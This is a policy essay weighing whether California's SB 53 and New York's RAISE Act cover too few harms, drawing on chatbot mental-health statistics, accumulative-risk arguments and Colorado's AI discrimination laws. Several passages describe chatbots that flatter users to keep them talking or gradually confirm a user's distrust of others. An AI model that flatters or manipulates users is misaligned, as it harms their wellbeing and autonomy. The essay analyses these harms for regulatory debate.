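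A more serious objection comes from the working group's own choice of historical example. Bommasani and colleagues used tobacco to show why companies should have to disclose what they know. Researchers had strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, and one 1954 study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The companies' own research confirmed the danger while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet. Much of what the companies knew came out through lawsuits, which ended in a settlement in 1998.

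Because cigarettes killed people one at a time, a 1950s disclosure law with a single-incident test would not have made a tobacco company reveal anything about lung cancer. The working group's other example of corporate secrecy, the oil companies' research on climate change, also concerns a harm that built up over decades. In both cases, the public responded slowly partly because the companies that understood the harm best misled everyone else.

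Bommasani and colleagues said they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives, and noted that many of those companies had published safety frameworks. A defender can also point out that lung cancer appears decades after the first cigarette, while a person who dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot leaves a record of the conversations. A family, a journalist or a court can find that record within weeks. This argument is good for deaths but poor for slower changes, such as growing isolation or a drift in political opinion, where no single event would prompt anyone to look.

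Irreversibility is a good reason to put catastrophes first, but some of the slower harms that the laws leave out may also be irreversible. The working group's third case was the security of the early internet. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that infected 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day. Researchers had warned about such weaknesses for years, but policymakers responded to incidents one by one and did not fix the underlying design. By the time the network became commercial, the flaws were very hard to remove.

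### Where the danger begins

A model acquires the ability to help make a weapon or break into a network during training, before any customer has used it. The developer can test for that ability first, and if it uses the model only internally, nobody else may be able to test for it. Whether a model rejects job applicants unfairly depends much more on the employer, who chooses the task, writes the instructions and decides whether a person checks the results. If the duty to assess a risk should fall on whoever knows most about it, developers should assess dangerous abilities, and employers, hospitals and banks should be responsible for how they use AI.

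The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a similar proposal in June of that year. Its rules for frontier AI would apply to large developers, while other laws would cover narrow systems that process insurance claims or recognize faces. The proposal notes that many harmful uses, such as identity fraud, are already illegal, but that others may need new laws. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, Howell (2026) argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models. Howell thinks developers cannot manage all the risk themselves and nobody should expect them to.

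The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, used a similar argument against parts of SB 53. They told the committee that other companies routinely adapt a developer's model in ways that could make it riskier. They wanted the bill to make clear that a developer isn't responsible for a model that an unrelated company has substantially changed.

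Newsom's veto message for SB 1047 supports the opposite view. A year before he signed SB 53, he complained, among other things, that the earlier bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. SB 53 ignores these factors too. The complaint has less force against SB 53, because Newsom was worried about strict safety rules for harmless uses and SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Still, he had argued that the setting in which people use AI should matter.

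The line between developer and user is also much less clear for chatbots. When a teenager confides every night in a chatbot run by its developer, the same company trained the model, designed the app and holds the conversations. If the model flatters users to keep them talking, as the committee's staff feared many do, the developer caused the flattery and can detect it. A biological attack, by contrast, also requires a person with a motive, materials and somewhere to work.

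The best reply is that the company knows about the teenager because it runs the app, not because it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A small company could do the same damage with a much weaker model. Regulating companion chatbots of every size would make more sense than adding emotional dependence to a law about the largest models. This answers the objection only if some other law makes companies study and disclose the harm.

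The reply doesn't work for harms that spread across many users of the same model. The committee's staff warned that if hospitals or financial firms all rely on a few frontier models, one flaw or bias could affect a whole sector. A single hospital would see only its own patients. The developer may not see any patients, but it alone knows how many hospitals use the model.

### Whether a short list produces better reports

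In the opening findings of *California SB 53* (ETO AGORA, 2025), legislators called for mandatory, standardized and objective reporting. Such reporting is easier when the law covers a short list of harms. When every large developer has to report on biological weapons, a reader can compare two reports and see which company tested more thoroughly. The attorney general can check whether a company ran the tests it promised. If the law also covered persuasion, loneliness, bias and employment, each company might write a few vague pages on every subject, and people who could have been testing models would spend their time on paperwork.

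*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, makes the general case in its title. Narrow laws also help companies that operate in several places. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared state bills with international rules and found that both repeatedly called for safety frameworks, disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation for a set of severe harms. A developer can use much of the same work to comply with each. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in October, just after Newsom signed SB 53, that states had produced many AI bills but only a few on potentially catastrophic risks.

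John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reason to prefer disclosure to technical mandates, but it doesn't support limiting the laws to catastrophes, because it would apply equally well to disclosure about a longer list of harms.

The short list of dangers hasn't by itself made the reports comparable. Each developer sets its own thresholds and chooses its own tests, so two reports on the same danger may have little in common. The Reason Foundation also worries that complying with the present law could become a formality, because large developers have to file summaries of their internal risk assessments every quarter even when nothing has changed. If that happens, the cause will probably be the lack of standards and outside checks more than the number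 of dangers, since the reports cover only three.

Defenders can accept this and still oppose a longer list of harms for now. If California can't yet tell a good report on biological weapons from a bad one, it would gain little from also collecting reports on emotional dependence. It should set standards and train auditors first. That order is sensible, but it justifies leaving out other harms only until the standards and auditors exist.

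### What the working group recommended and SB 53 left out

The working group, Bommasani and colleagues, did not endorse any bill. SB 53 later carried out only some of their recommendations, several of which went further than the law.

| Recommended by Bommasani and colleagues | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|
| Third-party evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | Large developers disclose how far outsiders took part, but need not use any |
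| More openness about how developers acquire data | No such duty |
| More openness about downstream impacts, the effects of a model once others use it | No such duty |
| Adverse event reporting to monitor harm after release | Reporting of four kinds of critical safety incident |

The last two rows matter most for the definition of harm. The working group wanted adverse event reports to show which harms arise in practice, so that existing regulators could act on them and legislators could find gaps in the law. These reports could cover bias or dangerous medical advice. SB 53 also requires reporting, but mostly of catastrophes, deaths and injuries. The working group's reasoning therefore supports a narrow duty to assess models before release better than a narrow duty to report harms afterwards.

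Ziosi and colleagues, who defended the law a year later as a source of evidence, wrote that California should do more. They wanted the state to build up its capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI would automate AI research completely and might advance extremely fast. All three proposals concern dangers that the law already covers or closely related ones. But if the law is meant to produce evidence where little exists, that is no reason to limit it to catastrophes.

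This defence isn't an independent second opinion. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the 2025 and the 2026 reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the first, helped to write the second, and has since joined Anthropic. Another of the 2026 writers now works at the California office that receives incident reports, and one of the advisers has moved to OpenAI.

### Critics who accept the scope

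Many people who think SB 53 is too weak don't object to its list of harms. For example, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposes using the law as a model for Congress and identifies four gaps. Nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their promises. The promises don't have to meet any standard, so a company could announce that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. A federal version would be hard to update. And the government would have no emergency powers, even if a company found that a model already in use posed a substantial catastrophic risk.

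ARI wanted stronger duties against the same dangers. It praised the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed because it required reasonable safeguards and banned the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York has since dropped that ban, so ARI's criticism of California now applies to both states.

In the passages the committee quotes from their letter, the business groups didn't dispute the list either. They objected to the penalties, the reporting deadlines and the risk to trade secrets. They also thought the law should apply to small developers whose models could cause a catastrophe, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a smaller developer with capable models.

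California's latest plans follow the same pattern. The recommendations Governor Newsom announced in November 2026 go further than his September order by calling for state safety standards and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. But the announcement lists no additional societal harm that developers would have to assess. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority into law.

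This agreement makes it harder to argue that the narrow scope is simply a concession to industry, since groups that want much tougher laws have also focused on catastrophes. The agreement is weaker evidence that the scope is right. ARI was writing about whether Congress should copy SB 53, and an organization that cares mainly about catastrophic risk has little reason to ask for a law on loneliness. The unions and child-safety groups that supported the bill may have seen it as one of several laws they wanted, particularly if they thought a narrow bill had a better chance of passing.

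## The case that widespread harms go unexamined

Many organizations that campaign against slow-building harms supported SB 53 even though it leaves those harms out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Oakland Privacy and the California Federation of Labor Unions among the bill's supporters. In Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), a group of organizations argued to Newsom for acting early on AI because policymakers fifteen years earlier had failed to foresee that social media would irreparably damage a generation of young people. But social media did its damage gradually and to one person at a time, so a law with SB 53's definition would not have required any platform to assess it.

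Most direct critics of the definition are researchers, and their complaints differ. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, focuses on employees who want to warn the public. Luskin calls the threshold arbitrary and too hard to prove, and points out that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal finance law, protects whistleblowers without a monetary threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also counts the high threshold and the short list of risks among the law's limitations.

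*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) objects to SB 53's scope, arguing that the law misses harms that build up across a population because it has no way of adding related cases together. New York copied California's definition, so the objection applies there too.

Some of the bluntest criticism came in 2024 and concerned SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, backed the bill but thought it too narrow, and feared that people would forget about other harms once the fight over it ended. He quotes a letter from Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren, who opposed the bill and complained that it largely ignored "demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes and worker displacement. SB 53 covers fewer kinds of harm than SB 1047 did,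 so the complaint applies to it at least as much.

Most of the other arguments for a wider scope come from writing about AI risk in general. They contain much of the reasoning needed to object to these two statutes, but they are not evidence that their authors do object.

### Large totals from small cases

Suppose a billion people use a chatbot, and each year it contributes to one death for every ten million of them. That makes 100 deaths a year, but they happen in separate incidents, so none meets the single-incident test. Suppose another model has a one in a thousand chance each year of helping someone carry out a biological attack that kills 10,000 people. Its expected toll, the chance multiplied by the number of deaths, is 10 deaths a year. The developer must assess the risk of the attack but not the risk from the chatbot, although the chatbot's expected toll is ten times higher.

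A formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) helps show how the two cases differ. The expected yearly harm from a type of attack is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that each one succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The paper applies the formula only to cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it also works for the chatbot if N is the number of users.

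| | Chatbot | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| N | 1 billion users | 1 attempt |
| P | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| h | 1 death | 10,000 deaths |
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 10 |

The statutory thresholds apply only to the harm from a single incident. A risk is never catastrophic under these laws if each incident falls below the thresholds, however many incidents there are. The probability only has to be high enough for the risk to be foreseeable and material.

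Financial losses can also add up to a very large total from cases that are each far below $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They warn that this yearly total isn't directly comparable to SB 53's $1 billion threshold, which applies to a single incident. They also cite the FBI, which received 859,532 complaints in 2024 reporting losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. These figures cover cybercrime with or without AI.

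The averages in the table don't show how differently the deaths would occur. Over ten years, the chatbot would contribute to about 1,000 deaths, while the attack would have a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people. A society may be able to correct the chatbot's faults as it learns about them, but it can't undo the attack. The comparison also depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the attack could kill 10 million people, its expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, a hundred times the chatbot's. The example therefore doesn't show that accumulated harms are worse than catastrophes, only that the laws can require a company to study the smaller of two expected harms while letting it ignore the larger.

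It is harder to establish whether the chatbot contributes to 100 deaths. Anterola and colleagues subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI, which is very difficult to do here. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 users would have died by suicide each year anyway, which is roughly the world rate. Among a billion users, that is 100,000 deaths, and another 100 would raise the total by 0.1%. Chance alone would typically move the yearly total about 300 above or below its average, so counting deaths would not reveal the effect. The chatbot might also save lives. If it prevented 150 suicides a year by persuading people to get help, 50 more people would be alive each year than if it didn't exist.

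A critic can accept all of this and still want the company to investigate. Drug companies have to report side effects even when a drug saves more people than it kills, partly so that doctors can give it to the right patients. Similarly, a developer that knew which conversations went wrong might be able to prevent the 100 deaths and keep the benefits.

### The signs of distress that OpenAI measured

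Developers have better evidence than death counts because they can examine conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied these shares to roughly 800 million weekly users, which gave about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 1.2 million in each of the other two groups.

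These are estimates of how many people show distress, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. OpenAI did not claim that ChatGPT caused the distress, and noted that such distress exists in every society. Some of these users may have been safer because they had ChatGPT to talk to. The groups also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

The signs are so rare that small detection errors matter a great deal. Suppose 0.15% of 800 million users are at risk, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would flag about 1.9 million people, more than 40% of them wrongly. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate some false positives and its estimates may change materially. Other writers have also stretched the figures. Gomez and colleagues apply the 0.07% figure to suicidal thoughts as well as psychosis and mania,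 although OpenAI did not include suicidal thoughts in that figure.

The figures don't show whether anything like the 100 deaths in the earlier example has occurred. ChatGPT would reach 100 deaths in a year if it contributed to the deaths of about one in 12,000 of the people who show signs of suicidal planning in a single week. The true proportion could be higher, or zero. Finding out would take a study that followed users over time, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires one.

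Some accumulated harms are harder to count than deaths because they may leave no clear record. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and plausible, and none breaks a rule. But over many sessions, the assistant may keep confirming the same story and learn which explanations the user likes, until the user finds it hard to consider any other.

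Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to underestimate harms like this. They give three reasons for it:

- Catastrophes are vivid and easy to describe, while a gradual change in someone's beliefs attracts little attention.
- It's hard to tell whether an assistant made a user lonely or a lonely user turned to the assistant.
- A researcher has to decide which outcome to measure, for how long and against what baseline.

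They argue that these difficulties call for better studies and aren't evidence that the risk is absent.

The difficulties aren't evidence that the risk is present either. Li and colleagues say that repeated use of AI is not harmful in itself, and they mention research in which people felt less lonely for a while after using an AI companion. The disagreement is about who should have to produce the evidence. For biological attacks, California's legislators required companies to investigate even though the evidence was incomplete. Someone who accepts that decision needs a further reason to demand firm proof of slow harms before anyone has to look for them. The best available reason is that waiting does less damage when a harm can still be corrected. This is a good reason for some of these harms, provided somebody eventually finds them.

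### What companies know about their users

Like the working group, the committee's staff used the history of tobacco to justify disclosure, although smoking deaths would fail the single-incident test. The staff quoted the working group's view that frontier developers know the most about their models' abilities and risks.

The gap between what companies know and what outsiders know may be even greater for chatbots than it was for cigarettes. Doctors could compare smokers with non-smokers without the tobacco companies' help, but outside researchers studying how a chatbot affects people usually can't see the conversations. According to Gomez and colleagues, developers hold almost all the evidence that something is going wrong and have the least reason to report it. People outside the company may see a user's breakdown but not the months of messages that came before it.

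Gomez and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models, which looked for signs that a conversation could undermine a user's control over their own beliefs or decisions. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Only a company with access to conversations from both periods could notice such an increase.

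Companies' disclosures to investors don't make up for the missing information. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies describe in their securities disclosures. The disclosures covered fewer than half of the incidents involving discrimination or privacy, and almost none of those that harmed society more broadly, such as through disinformation or surveillance. This is probably because companies tell investors about harms that could cost the company money. A company may be sued for discrimination, but it may never lose money because its model slightly worsened public debate. These omissions don't prove concealment, since the documents are meant to inform investors, but the public can't rely on them to learn about social harms.

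The tobacco comparison is imperfect because tobacco companies had research to hide, while an AI company may never have studied whether its users become isolated. A duty to publish findings could discourage such research, because a company that does none has no findings to disclose. SB 53 reduces this problem for catastrophic risk by requiring large developers to publish how they assess it, so a company that does almost no assessment has to disclose that. A law covering wider harms would need a similar duty to assess them, not only a duty to disclose existing research.

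OpenAI's figures can also support either side. The company published them when no frontier law required it, which suggests that voluntary disclosure can work. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that an earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 27% of more than 1,000 test conversations about mental health, and an updated version in 92%. The conversations were deliberately much harder than typical ones, so the low score doesn't mean that the earlier version usually failed people in distress. Still, people had used that version for weeks before OpenAI disclosed its weakness, and the company could decide not to publish the next set of figures. California's legislators considered voluntary publication too inconsistent for catastrophic risk, and nothing about mental health makes it more dependable.

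### Risks on both sides of the definition

Before explaining SB 53's definition, the committee's staff described a much wider range of dangers from frontier models. They used three categories from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that the working group also followed: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks arise because many people and institutions depend on the same technology. The table sorts the staff's main examples by whether the statutory definition could cover them, assuming a single incident did enough damage.

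| Category | Could be covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Chemical and biological attacks; cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight | Deepfake pornography; disinformation; scams that people direct |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | False answers; bias |
| Systemic risks | None | Lost jobs; market concentration; dependence on a few models; environmental damage; loss of privacy; copyright infringement |

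The staff took the right-hand column seriously, writing that the possible consequences for workers, equality, democracy and human rights were profound. They also quoted Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, a group known for its warnings about human extinction. Hendrycks feared that in a world full of persuasive AI, people would distrust any information from outside their own group and lose the ability to solve problems together, including the problem of existential risks from AI. If he is right, a law that leaves out persuasion omits something that affects how well society can deal with catastrophes.

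Senator Wiener responds to this criticism in the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, saying that SB 53 "was never intended to cover the field" and that other bills dealt with discrimination, job loss, deepfakes and scams. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* says the New York bill similarly leaves bias and effects on the workforce to future legislation. Committee staff often survey a whole subject before they explain a bill about one part of it, and a legislature that had to act on every danger at once would rarely act. These points answer the charge of inconsistency, but whether they also answer the charge of neglect depends on the other laws.

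A more fundamental objection is that the two groups of harm may not be separate. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause civilization to collapse. In the decisive version, an extremely capable system causes a sudden disaster. In the accumulative version, many smaller disruptions weaken political institutions, the economy and public trust over time. A shock that a healthy society would have survived then causes failures that spread from one system to another until recovery is impossible.

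Years of fabricated news could lead most people in a country to ignore official warnings. Automated trading could make its banks more fragile, and its hospitals could come to rely on a single model for routine decisions. A modest cyberattack could then disable that model. The combination would be dangerous, but none of the earlier changes would count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and the attack might look too small to count if an assessor considered it alone.

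Kasirzadeh's argument gives people who care mainly about catastrophes a reason to study slower harms, but it is a limited case for changing the statutes. It describes a possible route to disaster without estimating how likely that route is. The paper leaves open how to find the critical threshold beyond which a society can't recover, and a company would struggle to assess how much its own model contributes to such a long process. The argument also applies only to harms that weaken society's ability to cope. Unfair treatment of job applicants is wrong even if it doesn't make collapse more likely, so assessing it needs a different justification.

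Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to the field of AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is a terrorist attack or a biased decision. They think each project should then be judged on its merits. They also want researchers who study social harms to take part in political discussions of AI safety, because the boundaries of a field affect whom policymakers treat as experts.

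Their subject is a field of research, and a statute can reasonably cover less than a whole field. Someone could judge every harm on its merits and still conclude that a first law should deal with catastrophes. But that person would have to explain why each excluded harm deserves less attention or a different kind of law, and calling SB 53 a safety law and bias a fairness issue would not explain that.

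Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) began *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* with a draft that covered only dangerous abilities someone might deliberately misuse. They added discrimination and socioeconomic disruption after a workshop with people from universities, industry, government and civil society. They concluded that the most probable of the less visible risks would come from the cumulative effect of AI in critical areas of life. Their recommendations mainly address the companies that develop models, which goes against the view that only those who use a model are responsible for such harms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also treats slow effects on employment, education and public understanding as an essential part of assessing frontier AI, while acknowledging that these changes are still emerging.

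### What the critics propose

A legislature could add harms to the list. Raman and colleagues propose that developers set limits for eight kinds of risk, including persuasion, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. A California bill on companion chatbots suggests how a statute might word some of these. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's definition of "covered harm" includes severe and foreseeable psychological harm to a reasonable child, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. The wording sets no minimum number of victims, but it refers to harm that a chatbot has caused, which is easier to identify than the risk that a general-purpose model will cause such harm somewhere among its millions of uses.

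Other proposals concern the threshold. Luskin prefers the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced in 2025. It would protect employees who report a danger in good faith, even if the danger doesn't involve deaths or a minimum financial loss. The bill would help employees report a wider range of problems, but it wouldn't require companies to look for those problems.

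Gomez and colleagues would let an assessor group incidents that have the same underlying cause and occur within a set period. They borrowed the idea from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires banks and other financial firms to add together related computer failures. They tried the approach on ten cases, using eight criteria. In one case, thousands of people used the Grok chatbot to make sexual images of others without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. In another, users of several chatbots suffered psychological harm. No single image or conversation reached the threshold for international action, but the grouped cases did.

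This result depended heavily on judgement. When Gomez and colleagues used the numerical definitions in their scale, neither group of cases reached the required severity in any one category, because the scale had no good measure of distress or lost dignity. Assessors may also disagree about which cases share a cause. In the earlier example of 60 suicides, one assessor might blame a single fault in how the chatbot responds to despair, while another might blame 60 different illnesses. Even if they were grouped, those deaths would fall outside SB 53's list of conduct.

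For harms with no clear beginning or end, Gomez and colleagues suggest a separate monitoring system, which they compare to how banks handle fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises the alarm when losses exceed a set level. Developers would first agree on common definitions of harms such as emotional dependence, then measure them continuously and report unusual increases to the authorities. For example, if a service had 800 million weekly users and the share showing signs of suicidal planning rose from 0.15% to 0.20%, another 400,000 people a week would be showing those signs, and the company would have to report the increase.

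Such a system would not require proof that the chatbot caused any particular death. But it would produce false alarms, because the share could also rise when the company improved its detector or when something frightening was in the news. A more serious problem is that an alarm that responds only to increases would never go off for a company whose chatbot harms the same share of its users every week. Gomez and colleagues would therefore also make some fixed levels reportable, which requires someone to decide how much of each harm is too much.

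## Whether laws on particular uses of AI fill the gap

If other laws already dealt with discrimination, emotional dependence and other slow-building harms, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have little need to cover them. People who take this view think states should mostly regulate how people use AI, rather than the models themselves. The same model can summarize a novel for a student and help a landlord choose tenants. A bad summary does little damage, but an unfair choice of tenants can leave a family without a home, and testing the model can't show how people will use it in the future.

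In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) asked whether the threshold for regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. He thought a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. As an alternative, he could point to the more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days. The legislature's proposals that year had dealt with deepfakes, misinformation, online privacy and disruption to the workforce.

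Regulating particular uses of AI also has practical strengths. A law on hiring applies to a simple scoring program as well as to a frontier model, and it binds the employer, who usually knows the setting better than the developer does. Labour, housing and banking regulators already exist. The California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that other companies adapt a developer's model also supports this approach, as does Howell's argument for managing risk in the industries that use AI. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, but Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) attributes this to concern about innovation, so their opposition is weak evidence that they support use-based regulation.

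Newsom never claimed that laws on particular uses would be enough for catastrophes, and he went on to sign SB 53. The position to assess is therefore that a narrow law on models should cover catastrophes and laws on uses should cover everything else. Critics complain that nobody has to look for those other harms. Laws on uses answer that complaint only if they make companies look for harm before release, as SB 53 does for catastrophes. A law that only punishes companies afterwards may be useful, but it doesn't require them to look.

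### What the frontier laws leave in place

The duties in SB 53 add to a company's duties under other laws rather than replace them. The act also preserves existing rights and remedies, and the RAISE Act has a similar clause. A developer with a flawless framework for managing biological weapons risks can still face a discrimination claim, a product liability suit or a consumer protection case, and the framework would be no defence.

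SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from enforcing rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Los Angeles could not order those developers to run extra tests for biological weapons, for example, but SB 53 would not stop the city from requiring employers to audit their hiring software.

This clause gives the narrow definition an advantage. Because the clause refers to catastrophic risk, widening the definition would also add to the subjects on which cities can't act. If the legislature added emotional dependence to the definition and changed nothing else, California cities couldn't make their own rules on how frontier developers manage that harm.

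### Colorado's 2024 law

For two years, people who thought that other laws could cover the remaining harms usually cited Colorado. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024, making Colorado the first state with broad restrictions on how private companies use AI, according to the National Law Review. The act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or impact from the use of an automated system. It applied to "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence consequential decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a place to live.

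The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) set a broad test for whether an AI system influenced a decision. The system's output was a "substantial factor" if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. A recruiter who read every application but started with the software's ranking would probably have been using a high-risk system.

The act's main requirement was that developers, who make such systems, and deployers, who use them to make decisions, take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. According to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law would presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it complied with a list of more specific provisions, unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

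A deployer's duties included a risk management programme, an impact assessment of the system and a yearly review to check that the system was not discriminating. A developer had to give deployers the information they needed for the impact assessment. Both had to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused algorithmic discrimination, and a developer also had to report a credible warning from a deployer.

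This came much closer to SB 53's method than most laws on uses of AI do, because it required companies to look for harm and tell the state what they found. It also set no minimum number of victims. But deployers had to do most of the assessing, so a frontier developer could have released a general-purpose model without doing its own impact assessment.

### Delay, a lawsuit and repeal

None of these duties took effect. Polis had reservations when he signed the act and urged lawmakers to improve it significantly before its start date of 1 February 2026. They failed to agree on amendments in the 2025 regular session. In a special session that August, they postponed the start to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Polis then convened a group of industry experts, business representatives and consumer advocates, which proposed a replacement in March 2026.

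On 9 April xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI alleged that the act would force developers to give up the objective pursuit of truth and promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted discrimination intended to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

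The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups. Its complaint reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The act makes deployers monitor their systems' results and correct them when there is a risk of unlawful unequal treatment.
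2. Any system will produce some differences between racial groups or between men and women.
3. Deployers that fear liability will adjust their systems until the differences disappear.
4. The state is therefore pressing companies to take race and sex into account, which is itself discrimination.

The third step is the weakest because a company can often reduce a difference without considering anyone's race. For example, it can drop a requirement that has nothing to do with the job, or stop using postcodes to predict who will be a good employee. The exemption for diversity was easier to attack because the act explicitly allowed some unequal treatment. No court has ruled on either point.

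Instead, the two sides agreed to pause the case. On 27 April a magistrate judge ordered Weiser not to enforce the act, or any replacement that the legislature passed in that session. Once the state adopts final rules, xAI has 28 days to request a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. The order covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. Its wording does not limit it to violations by xAI.

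The legislature passed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, in May, and Polis signed it on the 14th. It repealed the 2024 provisions and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Because of the court's order, however, companies may have legal duties from that date that nobody can enforce for some time. If Weiser adopted the final rules on 31 December, xAI would have until 28 January to ask for an injunction, and the judge would then need time to decide.

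### What the replacement keeps and drops

| | SB 24-205 (2024, never in effect) | SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk programme, impact assessment and yearly review | Deployers | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Documentation for deployers | Developers | Developers |
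| Notice that a system is used in a decision | Deployers | Deployers |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Deployers, including the principal reasons | Deployers, within 30 days, including the system's role |
| Human review on request | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* also lets people correct inaccurate personal data used in a decision and requires developers and deployers to keep records for at least three years. A human reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the relevant evidence and must not simply default to the system's output.

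These rights help someone the software has misjudged because of a wrong date or a missing qualification. They are much less useful against discrimination, which may be visible only when someone compares many decisions. Suppose a company's software recommends interviews for 400 of 1,000 men and 280 of 1,000 equally qualified women. At the men's rate, it would have recommended 120 more women. Under the new act, all 720 rejected women receive an explanation of the software's role, but none can tell from it whether she is one of the 120. An impact assessment or a yearly review might have revealed the pattern, but the company no longer has to do either.

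The act leaves discrimination to existing law. It states that developers and deployers may be liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination statutes when a system materially influences an unlawful decision, and it requires courts to divide the fault between them. It also voids contracts that shift liability for a company's own discrimination to the other party. These rules could give companies a reason to test their systems voluntarily. But someone has to bring a claim first, and the rejected applicant, who is best placed to suspect discrimination, has only her own rejection letter as evidence.

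A frontier developer will often have no duties under the act. A general-purpose chatbot is exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use prohibit that use. An employer who ignores those terms and pastes 200 CVs into the chatbot may still be covered, because the exemption requires that no "person" intend such a use, and that could include the employer. But the developer must provide documentation only for systems sold, configured or licensed for these decisions. So the developer does not have to examine the model, and the employer only has to give notice and explanations, keep records and offer a review.

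Many other organizations are partly or wholly exempt. Most healthcare providers and health insurers have only lighter duties to patients, although the act applies in full when they hire staff. Insurers subject to an existing Colorado law on their use of algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business.

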